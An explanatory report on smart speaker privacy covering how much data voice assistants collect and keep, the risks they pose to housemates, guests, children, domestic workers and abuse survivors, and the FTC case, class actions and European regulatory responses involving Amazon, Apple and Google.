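Privacy labels are meant to inform people before they buy a device. Khatun and colleagues describe one that Emami-Naeini and colleagues designed after interviewing experts. It lists the device's sensors, the purposes of data collection and whether third parties receive the data.

Such a label could correct both underestimates and overestimates of what devices collect and keep. In a study by Al-Ameen and colleagues, about 30% of people wrongly thought their device collected no personal information such as their name, and 58% wrongly thought it kept their data forever.

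It is less clear whether labels change what people buy. In an online survey by Emami-Naeini and colleagues, people were more willing to buy devices that didn't keep or share their data. But when the same group interviewed people who had bought smart-home devices, most said privacy and security hadn't been a major consideration. Survey respondents have the label in front of them, with no price or discount to distract them.

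Labels can also become outdated, however well they are designed, because providers change what a speaker does after people buy it. A label printed for an Echo Show 15 in 2024 could have correctly described the device as able to process speech at home, but that description would have been wrong a year later.

Blocking traffic at the router would stop a speaker from contacting an advertising company directly, but it wouldn't achieve much for an Echo. In the experiment by Iqbal and colleagues, advertisers bid more even for the persona whose speaker had contacted only Amazon, and no filter could have prevented that without cutting off Alexa altogether.

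Some of the 15 smart-home users whom Zeng and colleagues interviewed had put devices on a separate Wi-Fi network. Doing this with a smart speaker should stop apps on the family's phones from collecting its name and hardware number, but it can also stop those phones from playing music on the speaker. The provider still receives the same data.

Only a local assistant, which handles requests inside the home, keeps them from the provider. Comparitech's *A complete guide to smart speaker privacy* reports that Sonos Voice Control processes every command on the speaker and sends no audio or transcripts to the cloud. Sonos therefore has no voice history to review, use for advertising or lose. A streaming service still learns which song to play, and Sonos designed the assistant mainly to control music.

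Nobody seems to have published an independent test of Sonos's claim, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give the speaker commands that don't need the internet, such as turning the volume down, and record its network traffic to see whether it sends anything in response.

For now, people can avoid cloud processing only if they want little more than volume control, because open-ended conversation requires it. Amazon's old setting was a compromise that kept the audio at home but sent a transcript to the cloud.

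### Resigned, or making a deal?

Companies can argue that owners know roughly what they are giving up and think it's worth it. Khatun and colleagues' results partly support this. In both studies, people who thought the benefits made up for the risks were more likely to say they would keep their devices, as one would expect if they were weighing the two. Many of the people Lau and colleagues interviewed also said they were trading privacy for convenience.

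The written answers in Khatun and colleagues' experiment cast doubt on whether this is true of everyone. Of the 130 people who answered, 77 said the report matched their expectations, 15 of them at least partly because they saw data sharing as routine or unavoidable. One wrote, "We are almost never given a choice but to accept their terms of service." A young participant in *Convenience vs. Control* similarly said "I just have to accept" after being worn down by an app's repeated requests for permissions.

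A larger group, 41 people, said the report confirmed practices they already knew about. The researchers had made the report up, so although these people may well have known that televisions collect viewing history, they can't have known that their own device sent the amounts on the screen. They look more like informed traders, but both owners and researchers can easily mistake feeling informed for being informed here.

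To make an informed choice, owners need to know the terms, and about half of those in Malkin and colleagues' survey didn't know that the companies stored their recordings permanently. The terms also need to stay reasonably stable. Someone who bought an Echo partly because it could process speech at home made a sensible choice, but Amazon later removed that option. They then had to either send Amazon their recordings or stop talking to a speaker they had already paid for.

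So some owners are "resigned" and others are "content", but it seems too generous to say that owners in general are "knowingly trading". We can't tell these groups apart by their continued use of the assistant, but their choices would reveal more where they can refuse without losing anything. Apple's and Google's customers, for example, can refuse to let the company store their audio and still use the assistant. Both companies must know what share of customers agree to storage, but neither seems to have published it.

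## What are the risks for family members, guests and workers in the home?

An owner may accept some loss of privacy for a useful smart speaker, but that decision affects everyone in the room. The account holder accepts the provider's terms and controls the settings, but the microphones also pick up bystanders, meaning people within range who don't control the device. Malkin and colleagues noted that some household members may have no account with the service and that visitors may not know the device is there. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) adds that companies write privacy policies for owners and rarely explain what happens to other people's data.

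A bystander's words can reach the provider, just as the account holder's can. They can also reach the account holder, who may know the bystander well and be much more interested than Amazon in what they said.

### What the account holder controls

An Alexa account holder can look through the household's saved requests in the app, including the audio if Amazon has kept it. If the speaker woke by mistake, the history may include part of a conversation. A HomePod owner has much less to look through, because Apple doesn't link the older Siri's requests to an account.

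Alexa also has an intercom-like feature called Drop In, which lets a person connect to a linked Alexa device from somewhere else and speak or listen through it, even if nobody there answers. Some families use it to check on elderly relatives. An Echo normally chimes and shows a green light when someone drops in, but a person in the next room could miss both.

| | Account holder | Other people in the room |
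|---|---|---|
| Saved requests and recordings | Can read, play and delete them | Usually need the account holder's login or phone |
| Storage, review and advertising settings | Chooses them | Have to live with that choice |
| Drop In | Can set it up and use it | May notice only a sound or a light |
| Microphone | Can mute or unplug the speaker | Can do the same, if they know it's there and feel able to |

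A guest can sometimes ask the assistant to delete what they just said, but they can't open the history to check that it did.

### Partners and housemates

People who live with someone else's speaker often feel that it is theirs too. For *Owning and Sharing*, Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea (2021) interviewed 19 people in the UK: four account holders, six people who lived with a speaker on someone else's account, and nine who had come across one as visitors. Five of the six called themselves owners, although the account belonged to their father or a flatmate.

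Users who felt like owners of the speaker still lacked the account holder's controls and knew little about how it worked. One was surprised to realise that the songs they requested came from their flatmate's Spotify account. Those songs presumably also appeared in the flatmate's listening history.

One interviewee discovered a speaker their flatmate had installed when it started playing music during dinner. They told the flatmate, "You should have asked before you put it there," but later grew fond of the speaker. Another interviewee, whose partner had put a Google Home in the living room without asking, never got used to it. This interviewee, a lawyer, pointed out that they hadn't agreed to the terms of service, though they might have agreed implicitly by not removing the speaker. The two account holders who had put speakers in shared rooms hadn't discussed it with their housemates either.

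Loss of control therefore did happen in these homes, though most of the people affected found it only mildly annoying. Meng and colleagues don't report anyone going through a housemate's request history. Few interviewees mentioned the history, so many may not have known it existed.

Account holders can lose control of the device as well. One had a Google Home in their bedroom, and a flatmate accidentally played the sound of a horror film through it. Google's default settings allowed this because the two shared a Wi-Fi network. The account holder took a long time to work out where the noise was coming from and how to stop it, and both were embarrassed.

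The interviewees were mostly students and young professionals, with an average age of about 26. A partner who depends on the account holder for money or housing may find it much harder than a flatmate would to complain about a speaker or eventually move out.

### Monitoring in abusive relationships

A Washington state court record contains an allegation that a man used Alexa to listen to his wife. According to Tech Times' *Ex-Husband Allegedly Used Amazon Alexa to Spy on Former Wife* (2026), he moved out of the family home after assaulting her, and a court ordered him not to contact her. In November 2021, while that order was in force, he allegedly used Drop In to connect to the Alexa device in her house. He also allegedly tracked her credit card purchases, got into her email and followed her in person.

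On 9 November 2026, an appeals court upheld a five-year protection order against him. A court commissioner had found that he kept her under surveillance, but the judgment doesn't establish what he heard through Alexa or how he still had access to it.

There is firmer proof of remote listening through another device. Elks, in an article carried by Global Citizen, describes a British man convicted of stalking his estranged wife. He had listened to her conversations through an iPad that was part of a smart home system.

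Charities had been warning about smart speakers for years. Groves (2020), in *Tech abuse*, explained that whoever controlled the Alexa app could drop in and listen to the home. Refuge, a large British domestic abuse charity, warned in its April 2024 newsletter that smart speakers could relay conversations to an abuser. Both warnings describe what someone could do, without citing any cases or figures.

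The most detailed research comes from Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*. They interviewed three survivors of abuse and 17 advocates, people who support survivors professionally or as volunteers, all in the United States. The interviewees described 39 cases of abuse through internet-connected devices. In one, an abuser used a smart speaker to find out when their partner would be at the grocery store, then confronted them there. One survivor saw the abuser's contacts on their smart speaker and realised that his account was connected to it.

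These cases show that abusers have used speakers to monitor and harass people, but speakers weren't the main tool. The researchers sorted the abuse into nine patterns, and speakers appear in only two: tracking someone's data and disturbing their home, for example by talking through a device. The devices listed under the patterns that involve watching or listening to people are cameras, video doorbells and baby monitors.

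### How common is it?

Nobody knows how many people have been monitored through a speaker. Stephenson and colleagues say that abuse through smart devices in general isn't yet as common as other kinds of abuse involving technology, and they had trouble finding people to interview. Their 39 cases, including the survivors' own, are fairly few given that the 17 advocates they interviewed had more than 148 years of experience between them, although many of those years came before smart devices were widespread.

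A German survey described in *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) gives some idea of what abusers use most. It asked 175 professionals at women's shelters and counselling services to estimate what they had seen in the previous four weeks. For every 100 consultations involving technology, they reported 91.2 mentions of an abuser getting into a woman's accounts or using her phone, 6.3 of Bluetooth trackers, and 2.8 of stalkerware, which is hidden software that monitors a phone. These aren't percentages, because one consultation could produce several mentions.

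The published summary gives no figure for speakers, but the figure for accounts could include some monitoring through speakers. A man who signs in to his partner's Amazon account to read her orders can probably also read what she has asked Alexa, and a counsellor would have no particular reason to record that as abuse through a speaker.

Refuge says that 59% of the women and children it supported in 2020–21 had experienced abuse involving technology, but that figure covers every kind of device and account, so it doesn't measure abuse through voice assistants specifically.

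Any count of known cases will also be too low. Smart devices rarely show who has been using them, so a survivor may be sure that a partner is listening but have no evidence to show the police. The partner may also be able to delete evidence. One survivor whom Stephenson and colleagues interviewed suspected her partner of watching her through a shared video doorbell. The doorbell logged live viewing, but he could have erased the entries before she got home.

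Fear of monitoring also does harm, even when no one is listening. SafeLives (2019), a British charity, reported on research with more than 200 abuse survivors and 350 people who support them. They worried that abusers could use devices such as Alexa to gain further control. Women often removed all technology from their lives, sometimes on a professional's advice, which left them more isolated and with less control. The research covered technology in general, so it's unclear how much of this was due to smart speakers.

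### Children

Children's voices can end up in the account holder's history, as one owner in Malkin and colleagues' survey discovered. Children's recordings have also reached providers, and Amazon has faced legal action in the United States for keeping them.

Parents aren't always the only adults who look through a child's voice assistant history. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 domestic workers in the UK, including nannies and cleaners. A few said that employers had asked workers to monitor what children, mostly aged 6 to 12, said to smart speakers. One worker who had reviewed a child's questions said it felt like an intrusion on both the child and the worker.

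If a ten-year-old asks a speaker about puberty because that's less embarrassing than asking a parent, the parent and the nanny may still see the question. Parents can have good reasons to check, especially now that assistants hold longer conversations. But a child who finds out about the checks may stop asking, or ask somewhere with less supervision. The researchers interviewed only the workers, so we can't tell from their study whether the children knew about the checks or changed what they said.

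Speakers may also strengthen the authority parents already have. *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022) describes research in which control over smart home devices followed the existing balance of power between parents and children. The person who brought the devices into the home had access to more functions than others did.

After a separation, a child's account can let one parent monitor the other's home. *When convenience becomes control*, a guide to abuse through smart home devices from the British charity SARSAS, warns that abusers sometimes use children's accounts for indirect surveillance. It advises survivors to check these accounts and any linked apps, but it doesn't describe a case involving a smart speaker.

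### Guests

Hosts don't seem to tell their guests about smart speakers. None of the people Meng and colleagues interviewed mentioned telling a visitor about one, or hearing about one from a host, although two visitors had been invited specifically to "meet" a new device. About half of the visitors saw a speaker in plain view, such as on a shelf. Others found out when somebody used it. One interviewee said visitors to their home didn't know about the speaker because of where it stood.

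Most visitors in the UK interviews were excited or curious when they first noticed a speaker, but four said they would avoid using one for anything personal, such as a health question or a phone call, partly because the owner or other people might have a record of it. This precaution limits only deliberate requests, and a guest who never speaks to the device can still set it off by accident. Owners in Malkin and colleagues' survey heard guests' voices among their saved recordings.

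Nearly all the visitors were sure that a speaker hears everything people say. If they meant that it sends everything to the provider, tests of the older speakers suggest they were wrong. But a host can't easily reassure a worried guest, because the guest has no access to the app and can see only the speaker's light.

Politeness may make it harder for visitors to object to a smart speaker. One visitor never used the speaker at the home of a friend's parents because it didn't seem polite. An account holder compared using someone else's speaker without permission to taking food from their cupboards. People who feel it is rude to use a host's speaker may well hesitate to ask the host to unplug it, although the interviews didn't test this.

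*Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that temporary visitors who don't know the owner often feel uneasy, while family and friends tend to worry less. Yet family and friends may be more exposed inside the home, because what they say could matter more to the account holder. The account holder could care a great deal about a sister's overheard remark about her marriage, but probably wouldn't care much about a remark by a plumber.

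According to *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy*, visitors would usually accept data collection if the data were anonymous. An Alexa history isn't very anonymous. Amazon may not know the visitor's name, but it stores the recording under the host's account, and the host will probably recognise the voice.

### Domestic workers

For nannies, carers and cleaners, the person who controls the speaker also pays their wages. In interviews with He and colleagues, some workers said they had come across voice histories that previous workers had left on an employer's speaker. "If her name is still stored, what about mine?" one of them asked.

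The former workers had therefore lost control of their data, which their employer and at least one stranger could still find. The worker who asked the question feared the same would happen to her but didn't say that it had. The researchers relied on workers' accounts and didn't inspect any speakers.

All 18 of these workers expressed concern about cameras, which worried them much more than speakers did. Earlier research by Abu-Salma and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite, found that domestic workers were generally comfortable with speakers and televisions but uneasy about indoor cameras. Workers' strongest complaints about surveillance are therefore not evidence about speakers.

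*Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) compares interviews from Jordan in 2022 with new ones from 2025. Workers said they changed their behaviour because they knew someone might be watching, and one said, "Nobody asked me... the camera was just there." Only two of the seven workers interviewed in 2025 had a speaker in the home where they worked. One of them said she couldn't relax, but her employer had a camera too. The monitoring clearly caused stress and changed how people worked, but here too it is unknown how much the speakers contributed.

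The evidence on workers' ability to object applies more directly to speakers, because workers depend on their employer just as much whichever device is in the room. Some of the UK workers felt unable to challenge cameras or speakers because they could lose their job, put their visa at risk or end up on an agency's blacklist. In Jordan, migrant domestic workers can't change employers without their current employer's written approval. Employers there had begun to defend monitoring by arguing that the country's 2023 data protection law didn't forbid it.

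### Would notices, guest modes or better switches help?

The simplest remedy is to tell people what devices record. Workers in the UK interviews wanted this stated in their contracts, and some wanted employers to delete the records when a job ends. A written rule would have helped with the leftover voice histories if the employer followed it. It would do less for a worker who can't afford to turn the job down, because she would still have to work near the speaker even if she knew about it.

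Employers may be unwilling to tell domestic workers about smart devices in the home. Choe and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that people were more reluctant to disclose these devices to domestic workers than to family or friends.

Meng and colleagues suggest a guest mode for visitors that would limit what the speaker can do. It could also stop saving recordings or mark them as possibly made without full consent. In 2021, Google gave the older Google Assistant a guest mode that keeps requests out of the account's history. Hosts might also like such a mode, since half the people interviewed wanted to limit what guests could ask a speaker to do. One didn't want visitors changing the temperature or unlocking doors.

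Meng and colleagues proposed a guest mode but didn't test it. A host would have to remember to turn it on, and a controlling partner could leave it off.

They also suggest that setup should pause until everyone in the home has agreed, and that the speaker could later listen for people who are regularly there but haven't consented. The first idea might have prevented the argument over the speaker at dinner. The second is flawed because the speaker could only notice that an unknown voice keeps coming back by storing some kind of voiceprint of a person who hasn't agreed to be recorded.

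A big advantage of a better microphone switch is that bystanders don't need an account to use it. *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* describes a 19-interview study that proposed "tangible privacy", meaning that devices should give bystanders stronger assurances through their physical design. For example, a switch that visibly disconnects the microphones would let a guest check from across the room whether they are connected. The red light on today's Echo doesn't convince everyone that the microphones are off.

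Anyone can turn a muted speaker's microphones back on, and using the mute switch may be dangerous in an abusive home, because a partner who listens through the speaker will notice if the audio stops. Stephenson and colleagues warn that trying to stop abuse carried out through a device can lead to more abuse, and that stopping it is nearly impossible for someone who still lives with the abuser.

None of these studies measured whether a notice, a guest mode or a new switch reduced bystanders' exposure. They show what people want and sometimes why an idea might fail.

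### Is any of this the provider's fault?

A provider could reply that it isn't responsible for how people treat each other at home. Some people who work with abuse survivors make a similar point. Refuge says, "Abuse is always a choice a perpetrator makes," and a specialist quoted by The Independent called technology abuse "a human behavioural problem". Amazon did not cause anyone in Washington to ignore a court order, and flatmates annoyed each other before smart speakers existed.

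This is a good answer to who is to blame for the abuse, but it doesn't settle whether the product makes abuse easier. A man who wants to listen inside a house he has left would normally have to get in or hide a device there, but with a feature like Drop In he may need only an app that is still linked to the speaker. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (Alshehri and Ben Salem, 2020) reviewed research on abuse by partners in smart homes and argued that the technology makes such abuse more effective and less risky for the abuser.

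One way to separate the two is to ask whether a different design would have helped even if everyone had behaved the same. A default that asked the account holder's permission would clearly have prevented the incident with the horror film in the bedroom, where neither flatmate meant any harm. Automatic deletion would have mostly solved the problem of leftover voice histories, even if the employer forgot about them. The flatmate who installed a speaker without asking is more to blame for that argument than Amazon, although Amazon lets one person set up a speaker for a whole household.

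The Washington case is harder to judge because it isn't clear how the man kept his access. A regular reminder of who could drop in might have alerted his former wife if his phone was still linked to the speaker, but if he controlled the account, the reminder might have gone only to him.

Stephenson and colleagues want devices to show who has used them and what that person did. A speaker, for example, could keep a record of everyone who has dropped in or opened the request history, which those people couldn't erase. But abusers described in the same interviews used records from garage doors and alarm systems to follow their partners' movements. A longer record of what everyone in the home does would give abusers more information, so the new entries should cover only the people who listen in or look through the history.

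## What have regulators and courts done?

Smart speaker owners and bystanders have both sued, and the US government has also taken action. Bystanders have less control over a speaker than its owner does, but they sometimes have a stronger case in US courts because they never accepted the provider's terms. Amazon, Apple and Google have agreed to pay a total of $188 million but have promised only limited changes. None of the main US cases has reached trial, so no court has found any of the three companies liable for what their speakers recorded.

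### Who can complain about what

Suppose an Echo mistakenly starts recording while a mother and a childminder are discussing a child's bedwetting. Lawyers have challenged recordings like this under three main legal theories, each of which protects different people.

A deception claim applies when a company told customers one thing about their data and did another. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring one under federal law, and customers can sue under state consumer laws. The mother could bring one if Amazon broke a promise to her. The childminder has probably never seen Amazon's privacy pages, so she would struggle to show that they misled her.

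A wiretap claim, which is about recording people without their consent, suits the childminder much better. Amazon is a party to the exchange when someone asks Alexa for the weather, but not when Alexa wakes by mistake while the childminder and the mother are talking to each other. Federal law allows recording if one person in the conversation agrees, so the mother's acceptance of Amazon's terms might count as consent for both of them. Some states, including California, require everyone in the conversation to agree.

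Other laws protect particular kinds of data. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA, gives parents of children under 13 the right to have their child's data deleted, but only regulators can enforce it. It covers services aimed at children and companies that know they are collecting a child's data, so it may not cover a seven-year-old visitor who talks to an ordinary Echo. Illinois requires companies to get written permission before they collect a voiceprint. A guest there could use that law without owning the speaker, but only if the company had made a voiceprint of them rather than just recording them.

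### The US government's case over Alexa

The FTC's case against Amazon followed a 2019 complaint by campaign groups, according to EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids' Privacy Violations* (2023). The government sued in May 2023 and announced a settlement the same day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) sets out the government's allegations.

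More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, which included their name, birth date and gender. By default, Amazon kept their recordings and transcripts indefinitely, including those of thousands of children who no longer used their profiles. Amazon said it needed the recordings to answer requests, let parents review them and improve speech recognition. The government replied that answering a request takes a few seconds, and that the other two purposes don't require permanent storage.

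The allegation about deletion is more troubling because it concerns people who had tried to protect themselves. Until mid-2019, when a customer deleted a recording, Amazon deleted the audio but kept the transcript and used it to improve its products. The play button and the text disappeared from the customer's screen, so the customer had good reason to think Amazon had deleted the transcript too.

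Amazon also kept location data from the Alexa phone app after customers asked it to delete the data. It discovered the problem in February 2018, wrongly marked it as fixed that October, and was still finding new deletion failures in early 2022. This is one of the better-supported allegations in the case because the government took it from Amazon's own findings.

The government alleged that 30,000 Amazon employees could access Alexa recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, and that about half of them had no business reason to. This is far more people than anyone had reported working as reviewers, though the government did not allege that all of them listened to recordings.

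The FTC announced that Amazon would pay $25 million and overhaul its deletion practices, and a federal court entered the order in July 2023. According to Security Magazine's *FTC charges Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings*, the order requires Amazon to delete inactive child accounts and certain voice and location data, and bars it from training algorithms on that data. Amazon must also tell users about the case and run a privacy programme for location data. Amazon denied breaking the law.

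The order addresses ignored deletion requests and abandoned children's profiles. It does less for adults who never delete their recordings, because the terms the FTC announced don't limit how long Amazon may keep those recordings. The $25 million penalty was also small, equal to about 35 minutes of Amazon's revenue, which the Justice Department put at more than $380 billion a year. The money went to the government, not to the families.

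### Why similar allegations didn't help Alexa's owners

In *Garner v. Amazon*, Alexa owners made some of the same allegations under Washington State's consumer protection law. In July 2025 the court let registered users sue as a class, but they later lost. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit to Review Alexa Privacy Damages Class* (2025) described the class as every registered user who may have had conversations recorded.

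On 31 March 2026 the US District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed the deception claim. The court found that Amazon had disclosed false wakes, its storage of recordings and its use of them to improve its services. It was willing to assume that Amazon's promise to delete recordings had been misleading. But none of the plaintiffs said they had tried to delete any, and none offered evidence of having read the statements they called misleading, so they couldn't show that those statements had caused them any loss.

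The FTC doesn't have to prove that a particular customer read a promise and relied on it, so it can act on conduct that customers can't successfully sue over. This matters for smart speakers because few owners read the privacy pages, so most would struggle to win a lawsuit over a false statement there.

The owners have asked the court to reinstate their claim. Amazon opposed the request on 15 May 2026, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. No ruling on it appears to be public.

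### What the court decided about other people in the home

The same order was more favorable to people who lived with an Alexa device that someone else had registered. Four of them still had wiretap claims, and the court let three proceed, but only over accidental recordings.

The fourth, Michael McNealy, had bought his household's first device with his wife and let her set it up for them both, so her acceptance of Amazon's terms also bound him. Lorlie Tesoriero's husband had bought and set up theirs, and Amazon couldn't prove that he had been acting on her behalf.

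Amazon had also written its terms to cover everyone who uses Alexa under the account. The court held that "simply using a tool, toy, device, or appliance" that someone else bought doesn't bring a person's injury claim under the purchase contract. Biometric Update's *Amazon Alexa voice biometrics privacy lawsuit* reported that, in a lawsuit over children's voiceprints, a judge likewise rejected Amazon's attempt to send the children's claims to private arbitration under its terms of use.

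Amazon argued that an Echo isn't designed to record conversations that people don't intend for it. The court answered that an Echo is designed to record speech, and that recording by accident makes no difference under Washington law. Amazon had more success arguing that many false activations are too short or garbled to count as conversations. The court agreed that some might be, and said somebody would have to examine the recordings one by one. Many false activations in the television tests lasted only a few seconds, so a lot of them might not count as conversations.

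Bystanders are most likely to worry that the court treated continuing to live with Alexa, after learning about false wakes, as consent. Tesoriero knew about false wakes by the time she sued in 2021, so she can't claim for anything Alexa recorded after that. This seems reasonable for someone who could have unplugged the device, but it would be harsh on a live-in nanny who learns about false wakes from a newspaper and can't risk her job by objecting. Better public information about accidental recording could also leave fewer people able to sue over it, at least in Washington.

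Under federal law, the three plaintiffs must still show that Amazon intercepted their conversations intentionally. The court noted that Amazon sold the devices knowing that about 1 in 100 recordings came from a false wake. Expecting accidental recordings at a steady rate is somewhat different from having an unexpected accident, but whether that makes the recording intentional is still undecided.

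The court refused to let unregistered users sue Amazon as a class, because each person's case depends on what they knew and what the device recorded. Even a complete victory would therefore help only three people. Few people would spend years suing Amazon on their own over a few seconds of audio.

### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

The suits against Apple and Google began in the summer of 2019, soon after contractors revealed what they had been hearing. Both groups of plaintiffs said that the assistants had recorded private conversations without a wake word, that contractors had received some of the recordings, and that the companies had used them for advertising.

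Apple agreed to pay $95 million under the *Lopez v Apple Settlement Agreement* (2025), which covers US owners and buyers of Siri devices whose private conversations Apple obtained through an accidental activation. A guest who had never owned an Apple device couldn't claim, even if a host's HomePod had picked up their conversation.

Few of the people eligible for a payment from Apple's $95 million Siri settlement claimed one. Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* (2026) reported 2.19 million claims from an estimated 85.2 million eligible people. According to iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*, claimants received about $8.02 per device, up to $40.10, and the payments totaled about two thirds of the fund. That is roughly $29 per claimant. If everyone eligible had claimed, the $95 million would have come to $1.12 each before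 lawyers' fees.

Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019 and to publish a web page explaining how to opt in to "Improve Siri", according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*. The deletion benefits users, though it comes late for recordings that reviewers had already heard. The web page explains a choice that Apple introduced in 2019.

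Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million to settle a privacy case over Google Assistant, and a judge gave final approval on 13 October. About 1.49 million people had filed claims, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*. The lawyers will receive about $22.7 million plus $1 million in costs, which leaves an average of just under $30 per claimant before administrative costs. As of 19 October, the court still had to enter a final judgment before anyone could be paid.

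The larger payments go to people who bought a Google-made device. They should get about $18 to $56, whether or not it ever recorded them by mistake. People in the "privacy" group, whose conversations Google did obtain by accident or pass to an outside reviewer, should get about $2 to $10. This is probably because the buyers had a stronger legal position. The judge had let them sue as a class for breach of contract in 2022, but had refused to certify a class of people with accidental recordings.

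Google's privacy group includes people who live with an Assistant user, so it covers some bystanders whom Apple's deal left out. But under the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026), anyone in the group who didn't opt out loses the right to sue over the same conduct, even if they never filed a claim. Google supplied account holders' email addresses so the administrator could notify them. A housemate without an account would have had to hear about the settlement from the account holder, the news or an online advertisement, so some bystanders will probably lose their right to sue without knowing they had it.

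Google didn't agree to change anything. The settlement rules out any order about its future conduct, so the $68 million is its only obligation.

### Do the settlements show that companies used recordings for advertising?

The settlements don't confirm the claim that conversations were used to target advertising, although a payment of $95 million can look like confirmation. That claim attracted more attention than any other part of these suits, and one anecdote helps explain why. Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* mentions someone who discussed a surgical procedure with their doctor and then saw a promotion for that treatment.

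Neither case reached a trial, where the plaintiffs would have had to prove their accusations. A company may settle because it did what the plaintiffs allege, or because a trial would cost more than the settlement and it might lose on some other point. Under its agreement, Google does not admit "any fact alleged". A judge can approve a settlement as fair to the class without deciding whether the accusations are true.

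Within days of its settlement becoming public, Apple denied in *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025) that it had ever used Siri data to build marketing profiles. The Record also quoted Apple as saying it had never made the data available for advertising or sold it to anyone. But The Record noted that Apple had acknowledged that contractors listened to Siri audio, so that part of the complaint is much better supported than the advertising part.

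Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports an accusation that Google recorded private conversations to target ads. Google denies wrongdoing but says the text of requests to the older Assistant can affect the ads a person sees. If Google didn't recognise that a recording was accidental, it might have treated the transcript like any other request. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would explain the alleged targeting without deliberate eavesdropping.

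### The Illinois case over voiceprints

The largest potential payout is over Alexa's voice ID feature. People in Illinois say Amazon created their voiceprints without the written notice and permission that state law requires. Amazon denies this.

In November 2025 a judge certified a class of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since 27 June 2014. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025) estimated the class at about 1.2 million people. The definition doesn't mention account holders, so it includes a teenager or lodger who has a voice ID on someone else's Echo.

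The law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one (Levine, 2025, *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*). If Amazon committed one negligent violation against each of 1.2 million people, it would owe $1.2 billion, or $6 billion if the violations were reckless. Amazon would very likely settle for a small fraction of either amount, but the fixed damages give the plaintiffs much more bargaining power than the owners in *Garner* had.

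Amazon and the plaintiffs failed to reach an agreement in February 2026, and in March an appeals court declined to hear Amazon's challenge to the class. The two sides planned to try mediation again on 29 October and report to the judge by 5 November. No settlement appears to have been announced since.

### What happened in Europe

European data protection law covers anyone whose personal data a company handles, so a guest has much the same legal rights as the account holder. For example, the guest can ask Amazon for recordings of their voice. But Amazon would need some way to tell which clips in the host's account contain that voice, and the guest probably wouldn't know when the clips were recorded.

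The data protection regulator in Hamburg, where Google has its German office, intervened most quickly. On 1 August 2019, about three weeks after VRT NWS reported on the leaked recordings, it announced that it had begun proceedings to impose a three-month ban on Google's staff and contractors reviewing Assistant audio. It had to use an emergency power because Ireland's regulator normally takes the lead on Google. Google told the Hamburg regulator that it had already paused the reviews across the European Union and would not resume them for at least three months.

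It is hard to say how much credit the regulator deserves, because Google also faced a lot of bad press. Apple suspended its reviews worldwide at about the same time without a similar order. But the proceedings did add a formal threat to the public complaints.

In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adopted its *Guidelines on Virtual Voice Assistants*. The Board accepted that a provider can process a request in order to answer it, but said that using the recording for other purposes, such as advertising, generally needs separate consent. It also said that a false wake can't count as consent, and that providers should delete any accidental recording they discover unless they have another legal basis for each use of it.

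The Board distinguished registered users from people who use a device without registering and people whom it records by accident, and said that providers must tell all three groups what happens to their data. It also recommended creating and storing voiceprints on the device rather than in the cloud, which Amazon uses.

These guidelines explain how regulators read the law but carry no penalties, and regulators have done little to enforce the law on home speakers. There seems to be no published European fine against Amazon, Apple or Google specifically for recordings from these devices. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, but for its targeted advertising, and Amazon challenged the fine in court. In October 2025, Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into Siri recordings after a French human rights group filed a complaint based on former contractor Thomas Le Bonniec's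 account. The investigation concerns practices he described from 2019 and is not a finding against Apple.

### Which data flows changed

Some of the most useful changes came while companies were under investigation or in the news, years before any settlement. Amazon introduced automatic deletion in September 2019, two months after the FTC first demanded information from it. That timing suggests the investigation mattered, though Amazon was also under pressure over its human reviewers.

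| Data flow | What changed | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Apple audio to human reviewers | Both now ask permission first | Press reports in 2019, plus the Hamburg proceedings for Google |
| Alexa audio to human reviewers | Customers can opt out, but review is on by default | Press reports in 2019 |
| Children's recordings kept on unused Alexa profiles | Amazon must delete inactive profiles | FTC order |
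| Transcripts kept after a customer deletes Alexa audio | The practice the government described ended in mid-2019 | Probably press and FTC scrutiny |
| Siri recordings from before October 2019 | Apple agreed to delete them | Siri settlement |
| Accidental recordings sent to providers | No limit on how often they may happen | No order or settlement required one |
| Alexa requests used to choose ads | Still allowed, though Amazon now discloses it more clearly | Research or lawsuits may have prompted the disclosure |
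| Requests sent to skill makers | No change | None of these cases was about them |

Regulators and courts have therefore had more effect on what companies keep and who may listen to it than on what smart speakers send. This is partly because a broken promise about deletion is fairly easy to prove from a company's own records. It is much harder to say how many false wakes a month would be unlawful, and neither the FTC's case nor the two settlements set a limit.

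### Were the payments fair?

California law, which the plaintiffs used in the case against Google, allows damages of $5,000 for each unlawful recording of a confidential conversation. The payments of $2 to $10 are far smaller. If a speaker had recorded someone by mistake once a month for five years, even a $10 payment would come to about 17 cents per recording. The once-a-month rate comes from the evidence against Amazon, so it may not apply to Google's devices.

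However, most accidental recordings last a few seconds and nobody hears them. Many people might consider $10 generous for a two-second recording of a quiz show. The plaintiffs also risked getting nothing, and the owners in *Garner* have received nothing so far.

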